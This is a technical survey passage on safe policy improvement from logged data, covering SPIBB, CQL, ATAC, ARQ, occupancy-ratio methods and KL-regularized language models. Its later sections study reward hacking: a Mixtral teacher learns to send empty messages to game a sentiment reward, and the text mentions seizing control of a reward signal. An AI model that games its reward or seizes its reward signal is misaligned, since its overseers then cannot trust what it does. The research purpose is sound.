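### A steel plant's launch rule

When a program made the decisions, its designers can inspect the baseline policy, but that policy may still not fit the model. Simão describes an example, a simulated steel plant where ladles carry batches of molten scrap through stations for melting, refining and casting. Processing times vary, and the plant has to cast similar batches one after another, so the timing of each ladle's launch affects how long machines and ladles stand idle. The simulator's built-in rule launches each ladle based on the time since the last launch.

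A 2020 study by Kosiorek, which Simão summarizes, modeled the plant as a Markov decision process based on the ladles' positions, with the built-in rule as the baseline. SPIBB steadily improved on the rule, increasing output and reducing idle time.

The new policy may not need the time since the last launch, but SPIBB needs it to copy the rule. If this time has 30 possible values, adding it to the state means the same log may have to cover up to 30 times as many states. If the model omits it, the rule may look random. Suppose the rule launches a ladle every ten minutes, and the recorded positions are too coarse to show when the last one left. The clone then launches a ladle with probability 0.1 each minute, so a tenth of its launches come one minute after the previous one. The log contains no examples of the queues this could cause.

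If the omitted time affects only the rule's decisions, the clone's average performance still approaches the rule's as the log grows, by the same argument as for several doctors. But the time may also affect what happens next in the plant in ways the recorded positions don't capture, just as a patient's need for a drug affects what happens to the patient. The clone can then perform worse than the rule, however long the log is.

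When the state is complete, a deterministic rule takes only one action in each state, so SPIBB has no well-sampled alternative to switch to. Simão tested this on a simulated computer network with a baseline that always took the second-best action. Ordinary SPIBB never improved on the baseline, but a version given information about which variables affect each other did, because it could use data from other states. Omitting a variable from the state adds variety to the logged actions, but learning from that variety is safe only if the omitted variable has no separate effect on the outcome.

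The launch rule also doesn't define an action for situations it doesn't normally produce. A count-based clone gives some protection against reaching them. In a logged state it takes only logged actions, and SPIBB can't add others, so the new policy reaches an unlogged state only if one of those actions has an outcome that never appeared in the log. This becomes less likely with more observations of the action, but it is a real possibility after two or three. In an unlogged state, the clone chooses at random and may launch a ladle into a plant that is already full.

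Simão advises practitioners to model such a system as a Markov decision process early on, so they can define the rule on the states the learning algorithm will use. He also recommends collecting data with a baseline that takes more varied actions. For an existing plant, the designers could extend the old rule to the missing states, which would be safer than relying on a cloned policy's estimates for them.

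## Continuous control with and without an explicit clone

Robot control usually involves continuous actions as well as continuous states, so a clone based on counts doesn't work. Some methods instead fit a neural clone and keep the new policy close to it, while others work directly with the logged actions and never estimate the baseline's probabilities. Most of the evidence comes from D4RL, a public collection of logs from simulated robots, in which a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. Papers usually report averages or medians on these tasks, which don't show how often a new policy fell below the old one, but one paper gives enough detail to calculate a minimum failure rate.

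### The early case against clones

Around 2020, several groups argued that explicit clones did more harm than good. *AWAC* (2020) presents a method that learns from a log and then continues learning from fresh experience. It reports that methods with an explicit clone did poorly in the second stage and were too reluctant to move away from the old data. AWAC's own constraint leads to a new policy of the form

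$$\pi(a|s) \;\propto\; \pi_b(a|s)\,e^{A(s,a)/\lambda}$$

where the advantage A(s, a) is the action's value minus the average value in that state, and λ sets how closely the policy must follow the old one. The log already contains actions in the baseline's proportions. One can therefore fit the new policy to the logged actions with weights $e^{A/\lambda}$, without knowing $\pi_b$. If the baseline chooses equally between two actions with advantages of 0.5 and −0.5, and λ is 1, the new policy chooses the better one 73% of the time.

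This is still behavior cloning on weighted examples. It avoids fitting a second network, but a network that cannot represent the behavior policy may not represent the weighted version well either.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made a similar argument for CQL, their method, which uses no clone. They expected clones to fail mainly on logs from several sources. On logs from a single policy, CQL was about as good as the best methods with a clone. On a log that mixed random and expert data from a hopping robot, CQL scored 110.5 and the best method with a clone scored 11.1. On the same mix from a two-legged walker, the scores were 91.1 and 2.7.

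Those differences are large, but the methods differed in more than the clone. The results are also weak evidence about better clones, since many clones at the time had a single peak and could not represent mixed behavior.

### A more expressive clone

Goo and Niekum (2022), in *Know Your Boundaries*, blamed the earlier failures on poor clones and on improvised ways of using them. Their clone is a score-based generative model, a type that had worked well for generating images. It is trained on logged actions with added noise and learns the direction in which each noisy action would become more probable. To generate an action, it starts from random noise and follows these directions in 500 steps. The resulting distribution can have several sharp peaks, and the model can also calculate how likely any given action is.

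The new policy may use any action whose probability under the clone is at least ε. Goo and Niekum prefer this rule to a KL penalty, which favors common actions and can pull the policy back to the old behavior even where a rarer action is better.

This threshold applies to an estimated probability, whereas SPIBB's N∧ is a number of observations. An action taken in one of two logged visits to a state has an estimated probability of 0.5 and easily passes, although almost nothing is known about its consequences. The rule keeps the policy away from actions with low estimated probability but offers little protection against sampling error in a small dataset. Goo and Niekum do not prove a safe policy improvement guarantee for it.

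Their algorithm, ARQ, samples 30 actions from the clone for each logged state and drops those with a likelihood below $e^{-5}$, about 0.007. It then trains a value network toward

$$y = r + \gamma \cdot \big(K\text{-th largest } Q(s',a') \text{ among the remaining actions}\big)$$

with K = 9 on most tasks and K = 3 in mazes. Using the ninth-best action instead of the best makes training more stable, since the highest estimate is often an overestimate. When it acts, the policy samples 30 new actions from the clone and chooses among them, favoring those with higher estimated values.

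The table shows total scores on 29 D4RL logs and 11 logs from Robomimic, a set of robot-arm tasks with mostly human demonstrations. IQL is a popular method that learns values from logged actions alone.

| Method | D4RL | Robomimic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behavior cloning | 1,099 | 701 |
| Score-based clone alone | 1,046 | 644 |
| Score-based clone and the old policy's values | 1,472 | 749 |
| ARQ, acting through the clone | 1,639 | 750 |
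| ARQ, acting through a separate policy network | 1,637 | 659 |
| CQL (no clone) | 1,538 | 281 |
| IQL (no clone) | 1,663 | 342 |

The D4RL results show that a good clone is no longer a disadvantage. They don't support "the necessity of explicit behavioral cloning" in the paper's subtitle, because IQL scored slightly higher without a clone.

The Robomimic results are a better argument for cloning, since CQL and IQL did much worse there than even ordinary cloning. But ARQ's 49-point lead over ordinary cloning comes almost entirely from one task, hanging a tool on a frame, where it scored 71 instead of 29. The score-based clone alone reached 70 on that task, so nearly all of the gain came from better imitation rather than from the learned values. The score fell to 3 when a separate, deterministic network chose the actions instead of the clone.

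The ablation in the third row of the table estimates the old policy's values and improves on them once instead of repeatedly. Repeated improvement added 167 points on D4RL, 112 of them in the mazes, where a good policy has to combine parts of different trajectories. On Robomimic it added one point. Goo and Niekum conclude that most of these benchmarks don't need repeated value learning.

Each of their own scores is an average of three runs, with settings tuned for each group of tasks. They report no failure rates and don't compare the new policies with the ones that produced the logs.

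### What conservative Q-learning guarantees

CQL adds a penalty to ordinary value learning. The penalty lowers the estimated values of actions that the current policy favors and raises those of logged actions, so an unfamiliar action needs strong evidence to look attractive. In a finite problem, Kumar and colleagues show that this amounts to choosing the policy that maximizes

$$\rho(\pi,\hat M) - \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\hat\pi_b(a|s)}-1\Big)\Big]$$

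The average is over the states that the new policy visits in the estimated model, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If the log contains two actions in the proportions 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty before scaling by α is 0.11 for always taking the common action and 9 for always taking the rare one. The penalty is infinite for an action that never appears in the log for that state.

According to their improvement theorem, the new policy satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

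$$\rho(\pi_{\text{new}},M^*) \ge \rho(\hat\pi_b,M^*) - \zeta$$

CQL never fits a clone, but its theorem compares the new policy with one. Kumar and colleagues define the comparison policy, $\hat\pi_b$, by the action frequencies in the log, which makes it the count-based clone, although they describe the result as an improvement over the behavior policy.

The difference matters when the log is small. If all four logged decisions in the earlier one-state example are bad, the empirical policy has value 0, so a new policy that always takes the bad action satisfies the theorem with ζ = 0.

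A guarantee against the true baseline needs an extra term for how far the clone falls short of it, as in the 2020 theorem for SPIBB. In this report's own interpretation, adding that term seems easier to justify here because the analysis of CQL starts from a bound on the estimated model's error that holds for all logged state-action pairs at once. Such a bound can also cover a policy chosen after the data were logged, like the clone.

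The theorem tells us little about robots, because the policy it uses for comparison is based on counts.

Later papers differ in how clearly they separate the two comparisons. *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a theorem of the same form and states that the comparison is with the "data-implied behaviour policy." *Behavior Prior Representation learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) bounds the improvement over the clone and the cloning error separately, which shows the error that a comparison with the clone alone leaves out.

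### Scoring a policy against the logged actions

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee against the true baseline without fitting a clone. Their method, ATAC, trains a policy π against a critic f, which estimates action values. For logged pairs (s, a), the policy's score is

$$L(\pi,f) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\big]$$

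where f(s, π) is the critic's average value for the new policy's actions in state s. The score measures how much better the new policy's choices look than the logged ones. The policy maximizes it, and the critic minimizes

$$L(\pi,f) + \beta\,\mathcal{E}(\pi,f)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the average squared inconsistency between f and the logged rewards and transitions. The critic is therefore the function f that is least favorable to the new policy while still roughly fitting the data, and a larger β forces a closer fit.

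With unlimited data, the guarantee has a short proof. Let Q be the new policy's true action values. By a standard identity, L(π, Q) equals (1 − γ) times the policy's true gain over the baseline. Q is perfectly consistent with the environment, so its $\mathcal{E}$ = 0. The critic minimizes the score and Q is one of its options, so the minimum is no higher than this scaled gain. If the new policy is the baseline itself, the score is zero for every critic. The best achievable score is therefore at least zero, and the policy that achieves it is at least as good as the baseline.

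The argument holds for any β ≥ 0. In the one-state example with unlimited data, β = 0 reproduces the baseline, which picks the good action half the time. With β = 1 the policy picks it 75% of the time, and with β = 2 or more it always does.

A small log changes this. If all four logged decisions were bad, ATAC would always take the bad action, whatever β is, because the log has no evidence that the other action is better. The finite-sample guarantee therefore allows a loss of order

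$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{\beta V_{\max}^2\log(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)N}$$

plus an optimization error. N is the number of logged transitions, which the theorem treats as independent draws, and $\mathcal{F}$ and Π are the sets of critics and policies. The first term has the same 1/√N rate as the bounds for cloning a stochastic policy, so ATAC avoids the clone but still pays a similar price for not knowing the baseline.

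The guarantee also needs two assumptions about what the networks can represent. The set Π must contain the baseline, as in the theory of cloning, and $\mathcal{F}$ must contain the true action values of every candidate policy. Cloning doesn't need the second assumption. ATAC's other theorem guarantees that a well-chosen β makes the new policy competitive with any policy the log covers well, but it needs an even stronger condition on $\mathcal{F}$.

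Wei and colleagues extended ATAC to problems with safety costs and improved the rate in that second kind of theorem from $N^{-1/3}$ to $N^{-1/2}$. Their reference policy need not have produced the log, so the method can't use the logged actions in its place and must be able to query the policy in every state.

### How often ATAC fell below the baseline

Cheng and colleagues list the score of the policy that generated each of 24 logs. Their own scores are medians of ten runs, so when a median is too low, at least five runs scored below the baseline. The table shows the number of logs on which each method's reported score was below the baseline's.

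| Method | Walking and hopping robots (12 logs) | Robot hand, human and cloned data (8) | Robot hand, expert data (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC, final policy | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| ATAC, best saved policy | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| ATAC without the comparison to logged actions | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| CQL | 1 | 8 | 2 |

ATAC's final policy had a failure rate of at least 50% on 10 of the 24 logs. It lost about one or two points on the expert data but far more on the human data. The human demonstrations of spinning a pen scored 207.8, while ATAC scored 53.1. For moving a ball to a target, the demonstrations scored 86.1 and ATAC scored 0.1.

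Cheng and colleagues tuned β for each log by testing policies in the simulator, so a user with only a log would probably do worse. The CQL scores come from an earlier paper, which may have used older versions of some logs.

None of the methods in the comparison improved on the human and cloned data. Cheng and colleagues suspect that their set of policies does not contain the baseline for these datasets. People may react to information missing from the recorded state, or change their behavior over time. Kumar and colleagues point out that the human data are also limited, which could explain part of the failure. The results don't separate these causes, but a larger log would fix only the shortage of data.

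An expressive clone doesn't seem to solve the problem either. On the four logs of human demonstrations, ARQ scored 74, 10, 0 and 6, while the demonstrators scored 207.8, 28.6, 86.1 and 25.4. The two sets of scores come from different papers, but differences in setup are unlikely to explain such large gaps.

The results on the walking and hopping robots are much better. In one test, ATAC beat the baseline for values of β from 0.01 to 10, while the version without the comparison to logged actions did so only in a narrow range. A wide range matters to someone who cannot tune β in a simulator, but the test used the best saved policy from each run, and identifying that policy also requires a simulator. The medians also don't show whether ATAC failed in none of the ten runs or in four, which would require a direct count of failures, as in the helicopter experiment.

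### Recovering a policy from occupancy ratios

PRO-RL, the 2022 method of Zhan and colleagues, first works out how often a good policy should visit each state-action pair, and only then what that policy is. Like CoinDICE, it estimates the ratio w(s, a) between a policy's occupancy and the distribution of pairs in the log. It looks for the ratio with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for moving far from the log. This step doesn't need the baseline's action probabilities, but turning the ratio into a policy does:

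$$\pi(a|s) \;\propto\; w(s,a)\,\pi_b(a|s)$$

If w is 2 for an action, the new policy should take that action twice as often as it appears in the log, but the action's actual frequency depends on the baseline. CoinDICE avoided this problem because it evaluated a candidate policy whose probabilities were already known.

When the baseline is unknown, Zhan and colleagues clone the *new* policy. They estimate w on one part of the log and fit a policy to the actions in the other part, weighted by w. They fit it by minimizing an estimate of the total difference in action probabilities. They don't use maximum likelihood because its analysis needs a bound on the KL divergence, which PRO-RL does not provide. AWAC also fits a policy to weighted actions, but with different weights.

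With $n_1$ transitions for estimating w and $n_2$ for cloning, the loss relative to the best policy under the penalty is at most

$$\frac{4B}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{6\log(4|\Pi|/\delta)}{n_2}} + \frac{50}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon(n_1)}{\alpha M}}$$

B is the largest allowed ratio, α is the weight of the penalty, and M is a constant describing the penalty's curvature. The error ε($n_1$) shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n_1}$ if there are also enough samples of initial states. The second term therefore shrinks like $n_1^{-1/4}$, more slowly than the cloning term. Zhan and colleagues conclude that cloning hardly changes the amount of data needed.

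That is true of the rates, but the constants differ. The factor of 50 falls to 4 when the baseline is known, and at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$, making up for this 12.5-fold difference takes about 24,000 times as much data. The cloning term is also large. For 50 states, four actions, probabilities in whole percentages, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and B = 10, reducing the term to 0.1 on a scale where no policy can lose more than 1 takes about 230 billion transitions.

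The theorem compares the new policy with the best penalized policy, but it also implies a guarantee against the baseline if the log has the baseline's occupancy. The baseline is then one of the options, with w = 1 everywhere. Because the penalty is convex and w averages 1, no option has a smaller penalty than the baseline. The best penalized policy therefore earns at least as much reward as the baseline. This argument is an addition to the paper's result, and the bound it gives is as loose as the original.

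Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Linear-Programming Framework for Offline RL with General Function Approximation*, replace PRO-RL's penalty with constraints that keep the estimated occupancies close to ones a real policy could produce. This improves the rate for the loss relative to the truly optimal policy from $n^{-1/6}$ to $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the error takes 4 times as much data instead of 64. One version of the result needs a stronger assumption about the function classes, and another needs a clear gap between the best and second-best actions. The main algorithms still assume the baseline's probabilities are known, but an appendix extends them to an unknown baseline.

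### Safe improvement with a learned world model

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) brings safe policy improvement to tasks with images and neural networks. The setting is online, so the learner always improves on its own current policy, whose probabilities are known exactly. The learner also trains a world model, a network that predicts rewards and transitions in a compressed version of the state.

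The theory limits how far each update may change any action's probability:

$$2 - C \;\le\; \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s)} \;\le\; C, \qquad 1 < C < \frac1\gamma$$

If the world model predicts an improvement, the true improvement is smaller by at most

$$\zeta = T\Big(\frac{L_R}{\gamma} + K L_P\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{1/D-\gamma}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

T is the average episode length, and $L_R$ and $L_P$ are the model's average errors in rewards and transitions on the current policy's data. K measures how sensitive values are to small changes in the compressed state, and D is the largest ratio in the update. Unlike the bounds for finite problems, this one doesn't contain the number of states, but it is still very loose. With γ = 0.99, D = 1.005 and episodes of 1,000 steps, an average reward error of 0.001 gives a ζ of about 300, even if the model predicts transitions perfectly. That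 is about three times the largest possible return, which is 100 when rewards are at most 1 per step.

The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, replaces the strict limit with a softer one from PPO, a standard method that removes the incentive for large changes in action probabilities. On 57 Atari games with added randomness, DeepSPI scored better overall than PPO, both with and without a similar world model. A variant that learned from trajectories generated by the world model is closer to what the theorem describes, but it had a lower median score than the methods that didn't use generated trajectories. Delgrange and colleagues report overall performance, not how often an update made the policy worse.

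This limit would be difficult to apply to a log with an unknown baseline. At γ = 0.99, the theorem allows each probability to change by only about 1%. A clone's error can be far larger, as in the earlier example of 3 occurrences in 40 visits, so even the clone itself could fall outside the permitted range around the true baseline.

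## Language models held close to an imitated policy

Developers who train a language model with reinforcement learning often add a penalty that keeps the new policy near an old one. The old policy is usually a base model, a network that has learned to predict human text. Each action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word), and training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{reward}] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)$$

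where β is the base model and λ sets the strength of the penalty. β is a program, so its probabilities are known exactly. But β is also a clone, because it only imitates the people who wrote the text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, ask whether a policy that stays close to the imitator also stays close to the people. The people play the role of the baseline here, although the aim is to avoid particular bad outcomes that they would avoid, not to match their average return.

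### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Suppose there are two possible actions, and the trusted policy τ never takes the harmful one, while the imitator β takes it with probability 1%. Then KL(τ‖β) is about 0.01, so β is an excellent imitation by the usual measure. If a new policy π is equal to β, KL(π‖β) is 0, but KL(π‖τ) is infinite because π sometimes takes the harmful action and τ never does. Cohen and colleagues show in their first proposition that KL(π‖τ) can be infinite however small the other two divergences are.

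Keeping both KL(τ‖β) and KL(π‖β) small puts no limit on KL(π‖τ), where τ is the people's policy, β is the imitator, and π is the new policy. With enough data, maximum likelihood training makes KL(τ‖β) small. This divergence is an average over people's actions, so it penalizes the imitator heavily for giving too little probability to something people do, but very little for giving some probability to something they never do. The penalty on the new policy controls KL(π‖β), which is an average over the new policy's actions.

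Although the divergence is infinite, the chance of harm under β is only 1%. A faulty reward function can make it much higher. If the reward is 1 for the harmful action and 0 for the other, and λ is 0.1, the best policy under the penalty has probabilities proportional to $\beta(a)\,e^{r(a)/\lambda}$. It takes the harmful action 99.6% of the time, and its divergence from β is about 4.6 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

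The penalty for taking an action that never appears in the data grows slowly as data is added. A smoothed clone with four actions and n visits to a state gives such an action probability 1/(n + 4), so the penalty for always taking it is log(n + 4). That is 1.9 nats after 3 visits, 6.9 after 1,000 and 13.8 after a million. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* assumes a minimum action probability, which also has the side effect of making the penalty finite for actions the expert would never take.

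### Little constraint in new situations

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealized imitator, ξ, which uses Solomonoff induction. ξ predicts the next action by taking a weighted average over all computable predictors. It gives each predictor a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where ℓ is the length of the predictor's program in bits, and updates the weights as data arrive. The theorem also uses K(x), the length of the shortest program that produces x.

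Let U be the utility function that the learner maximizes, and let V* be the highest expected utility it could reach according to ξ. Suppose an event E happens for the first time, after a history h. Then for any value v below V*, there is a policy π that achieves more than v and satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big) \quad\text{bits}$$

The constant d covers the code for a search procedure and a few conditional statements. The divergence covers the rest of the learner's life and takes the worst case over what it might observe. (The published formula divides the right-hand side by log 2, but the proof supports this tighter version.)

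When something new happens that is easy to describe, an agent can follow a nearly optimal policy while diverging from the learned imitation policy by a fixed total amount. That amount doesn't depend on how long the agent then runs or how careful the imitated people were.

The proof modifies each program in the mixture so that it behaves as before until E happens, then searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it. If this adds Δ bits to the program's length, the modified program has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the prior weight of the original. The two programs make the same predictions until E happens, so earlier data cannot change the ratio of their weights. When E happens, at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight therefore belongs to programs that predict the nearly optimal policy. The logarithm of the ratio of that policy's probabilities to the imitator's thus never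 exceeds Δ bits. If the added instruction takes 30 bits to describe, the bound is about 21 nats, however long the policy is followed.

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data only raises the complexity of the simplest event still to come, and it does so extremely slowly. One simple event, for example, is reaching a time step that is a power of two. After a trillion steps, the next such step is 2⁴⁰, and describing it takes the six binary digits of 40 plus a fixed overhead. After a trillion trillion steps, the next is 2⁸⁰, which takes seven digits plus the same overhead. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

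Replacing KL with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two policies assign to any event, would make things worse. Under such a limit, the policy raises the probability only of actions that maximize the faulty utility, even when β imitates the people perfectly. A limit on KL at least rules out any outcome that has zero probability under β.

The theorem shows that a bad policy can satisfy the limit on divergence from the imitated policy, but not that training will find one. The result is alarming only if we also assume that nearly maximal reward comes only from strategies we don't want, such as seizing control of the reward signal. Solomonoff induction is also uncomputable, so nobody can run it. I expect a real network to only partly share its tendency not to rule out simple behavior, and the extent is an empirical question.

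### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model much weaker than those of 2026. Mixtral wrote both sides of a chat between a teacher and a student, and reinforcement learning changed only the teacher's side. After each student reply, a classifier scored from 0 to 1 how positive it was, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each chat ended after 256 tokens. The base policy was unmodified Mixtral.

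The usual fixed penalty per token didn't work because the reward outweighed it once the teacher found a high-reward strategy. A penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the teacher from learning at all. Cohen and colleagues instead gave the teacher a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per chat and designed the network to stay within it.

The teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then tends to send empty replies, which the classifier scores as neutral, at 0.5. Short turns leave room for more turns, and the rewards add up. The first empty messages use most of the budget because Mixtral rarely leaves a turn blank. After a few of them, Mixtral predicts more, so continuing uses almost none of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more turns. With 10 nats, it sent empty messages only part of the time.

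Doubling the length of the chat with the same total KL budget halved the average KL per token. Empty messages were still about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats, and became more frequent with 20. A low average KL per token is therefore little reassurance in a long conversation.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the policy that had moved less from Mixtral.

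| Comparison | Less optimized policy "better" | Less optimized policy "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat teacher | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat teacher | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against the 20-nat teacher | 82.3% | 85.7% |

These results show that a modest KL budget can allow a large, unwelcome change in behavior. They are weaker evidence about the gap between the imitator and the people it imitates, because nobody can compute the people's probabilities. Cohen and colleagues point out that e¹⁰ is about 22,000, and doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. Their doubt is plausible, but at 20 nats the corresponding figure is one in 485 million, and a budget that large would permit very strange behavior even if Mixtral copied people perfectly.

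The experiment covers one task and seven training runs, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because the teacher hadn't learned to earn enough reward. It also doesn't test one step of the theory, that a behavior can be simple because it maximizes reward, since silence is simple for other reasons. Replications on newer models are hard to find.

### Reward errors and later practice

A KL penalty can also fail when the base policy is exactly right. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study rewards that equal true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, a policy can get an enormous reward while barely diverging from the base policy in KL and being no more useful.

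Suppose the reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the imitated policy. Raising the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a million to 1% adds at least about 10 to the average reward and 0.08 nats to the KL divergence from that policy. Raising the chance of an error above a million to one in 100,000 adds as much reward but only about 0.00015 nats. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of utility, weakening the KL penalty leads to ever higher utility. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked mostly light-tailed. The highest-scoring input found by an adversarial search was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

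Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models were KL-regularized to a predictive base policy, but this soon became outdated. *DAPO* (2025), an open system for training models on long reasoning, drops the KL penalty because such training has to move the model far from its starting point. It uses a rule to reward correct answers, which leaves less room for the reward errors that the penalty is meant to limit.

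Other recent results are mixed. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, found that without the penalty the policy lost much of its variety and offline scores became worse predictors of success in live tasks. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that steering training toward regions where the reward is more accurate worked better than a KL penalty across several language-model tasks. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared ways of estimating the penalty's divergence during training and found that one of them led to partial or complete collapse at every penalty strength tested.

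*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes penalizing changes in occupancy with the chi-squared divergence, which rises much faster than KL for rare behavior. If a policy always takes an action with a base probability of 1%, the penalty is 4.6 under KL and 99 under chi-squared. CQL's penalty has the same form. In the two-action example, chi-squared would penalize amplifying the harmful action far more, but a policy equal to the imitator would still take that action 1% of the time without being penalized.

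None of these papers measures how far the tuned model is from the people whom the base model imitates. They therefore provide evidence on whether the penalty is useful, but not on whether keeping the tuned model close to the base model also keeps it close to those people.

### Clones that are too certain away from the data

The ideal Bayesian imitator gives probability to many actions in new situations, which makes the penalty too weak. Neural clones of robot demonstrations can have the opposite fault. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studies clones that predict a normal distribution over continuous actions. Maximum likelihood training fits the mean and variance near the demonstrations but doesn't control them elsewhere. In states far from the data, the predicted variance shrank toward zero during training,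 even though the clone had no basis for such precise predictions.

For normal distributions, the KL penalty contains the term

$$\frac{(\mu_{\pi}-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}$$

where $\mu_{\pi}$ is the new policy's mean action and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$ are the clone's mean and variance. If the means differ by 0.5, this term is 12.5 at a variance of 0.01 and 125 at 0.001. The gradient, which determines how far each training step moves the policy, grows in the same proportion. The penalty then drags the new policy toward the clone's worst guesses, or makes training unstable.

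Rudner and colleagues confirmed this by changing only the variance of a clone whose mean actions earned 60% of the optimal score. Smaller variances produced larger gradients and slowed or prevented learning. Common remedies such as ensembles of networks did not fully prevent the collapse.

They solve this by using a Gaussian process as the clone, since its variance is small near the demonstrations and grows away from them. On a simulated door-opening task with 25 demonstrations, the new method reached a 90% success rate within 100,000 steps, while AWAC needed four times as many. In a more direct test, they gave every clone the same mean actions and varied only how it estimated the variance. The success rate was nearly 100% with the Gaussian process and at most 20% with the neural alternatives. This is good evidence that the variance was the problem, although the test covers only one task.

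The extra training time grows with the number of demonstrations. On a running robot, one round of training took 16 seconds instead of 12 with 1,000 data points, and 47 seconds with 15,000. A single demonstration of 1,000 steps worked as well on this task as all 15 demonstrations.

Rudner and colleagues' learner can try actions in the simulator and see the results, so it benefits from more freedom in unfamiliar states. A learner with only a log can't test actions this way, and if the imitated policy had a wide distribution away from the data, the penalty would be weaker where the value estimates are least reliable.

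### Where SPIBB copies and a KL penalty leaves room

Suppose again that a clone gives an action 1% probability in some state and that the action's estimated value is high. If the action has fewer than N∧ observations there, SPIBB keeps its probability at 1%. The new policy inherits the clone's error but doesn't increase it in that state. The error can still matter more if the new policy visits the state more often. A KL penalty with the numbers above instead lets the action's probability rise to 99.6%.

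Like Goo and Niekum's threshold, the penalty does not depend on how much data supports the clone's probability for an action. An action seen once in 100 visits and one seen 1,000 times in 100,000 both have a probability of 1%, so the penalty for always taking either is 4.6 nats. With N∧ = 7, SPIBB would keep the first action's probability at 1% but could always take the second.

In a state missing from the log, a count-based clone chooses uniformly among the actions, and so does SPIBB. A learner under a KL penalty can instead pick the action with the highest estimated value, even though the log contains no evidence about any action there. With four actions, its KL divergence from the clone in that state is then at most log 4, or about 1.4 nats. Neither result is safe, but SPIBB doesn't favor actions whose values are overestimated.

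SPIBB's rule doesn't work for text because almost every long conversation is new. Every action would count as rare, so the algorithm would return the base model unchanged.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty but changing the imitator. Their remedy comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This imitator ranks its candidate models of the people by posterior weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each action, it then uses the *lowest* probability that any of the remaining models gives:

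$$\nu_{\alpha}(a|h) = \min_{\nu \in \text{top set}} \nu(a|h)$$

Suppose one model, with weight 0.8, predicts that people never take the harmful action, and another, with weight 0.2, predicts that they take it with probability 0.05. The ordinary Bayesian average gives the harmful action a probability of 0.01. The pessimistic imitator takes the harmful action with probability 0 and the other action with probability 0.95. With the remaining probability of 0.05, it asks a person to choose.

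Let μ be the true model of the people. If α is below δ times μ's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, μ stays in the top set forever. As long as it does, no action has a higher probability under the imitator than under μ, and therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_{\alpha}) \ge \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$$

Any policy within a given budget of the pessimistic imitator is then within the same budget of the people being imitated. This inference fails for an ordinary clone.

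The price is that somebody has to remain available to answer, as in Sharma and colleagues' method of deferring to the old decision-makers. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests for help become rarer over time. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and A is the set of actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\Big] \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w(\mu)}+12\Big)$$

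where w(μ) is the true model's prior weight.

The method is illustrated with an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator has 531,441 candidate models, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. After 1,000 steps, the probabilities that models in the top set gave to one recommendation still ranged from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator used the lowest, 0.11. It asked for help about 487 times on average over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

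The bound is far more pessimistic than that result. With equal prior weights, its right-hand side is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so it gives no useful guarantee for any run of realistic length. The example also includes the true model among the candidates, as the theorems require. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this assumption will often be unrealistic for real people, and that choosing α requires a guess at the true model's prior weight.

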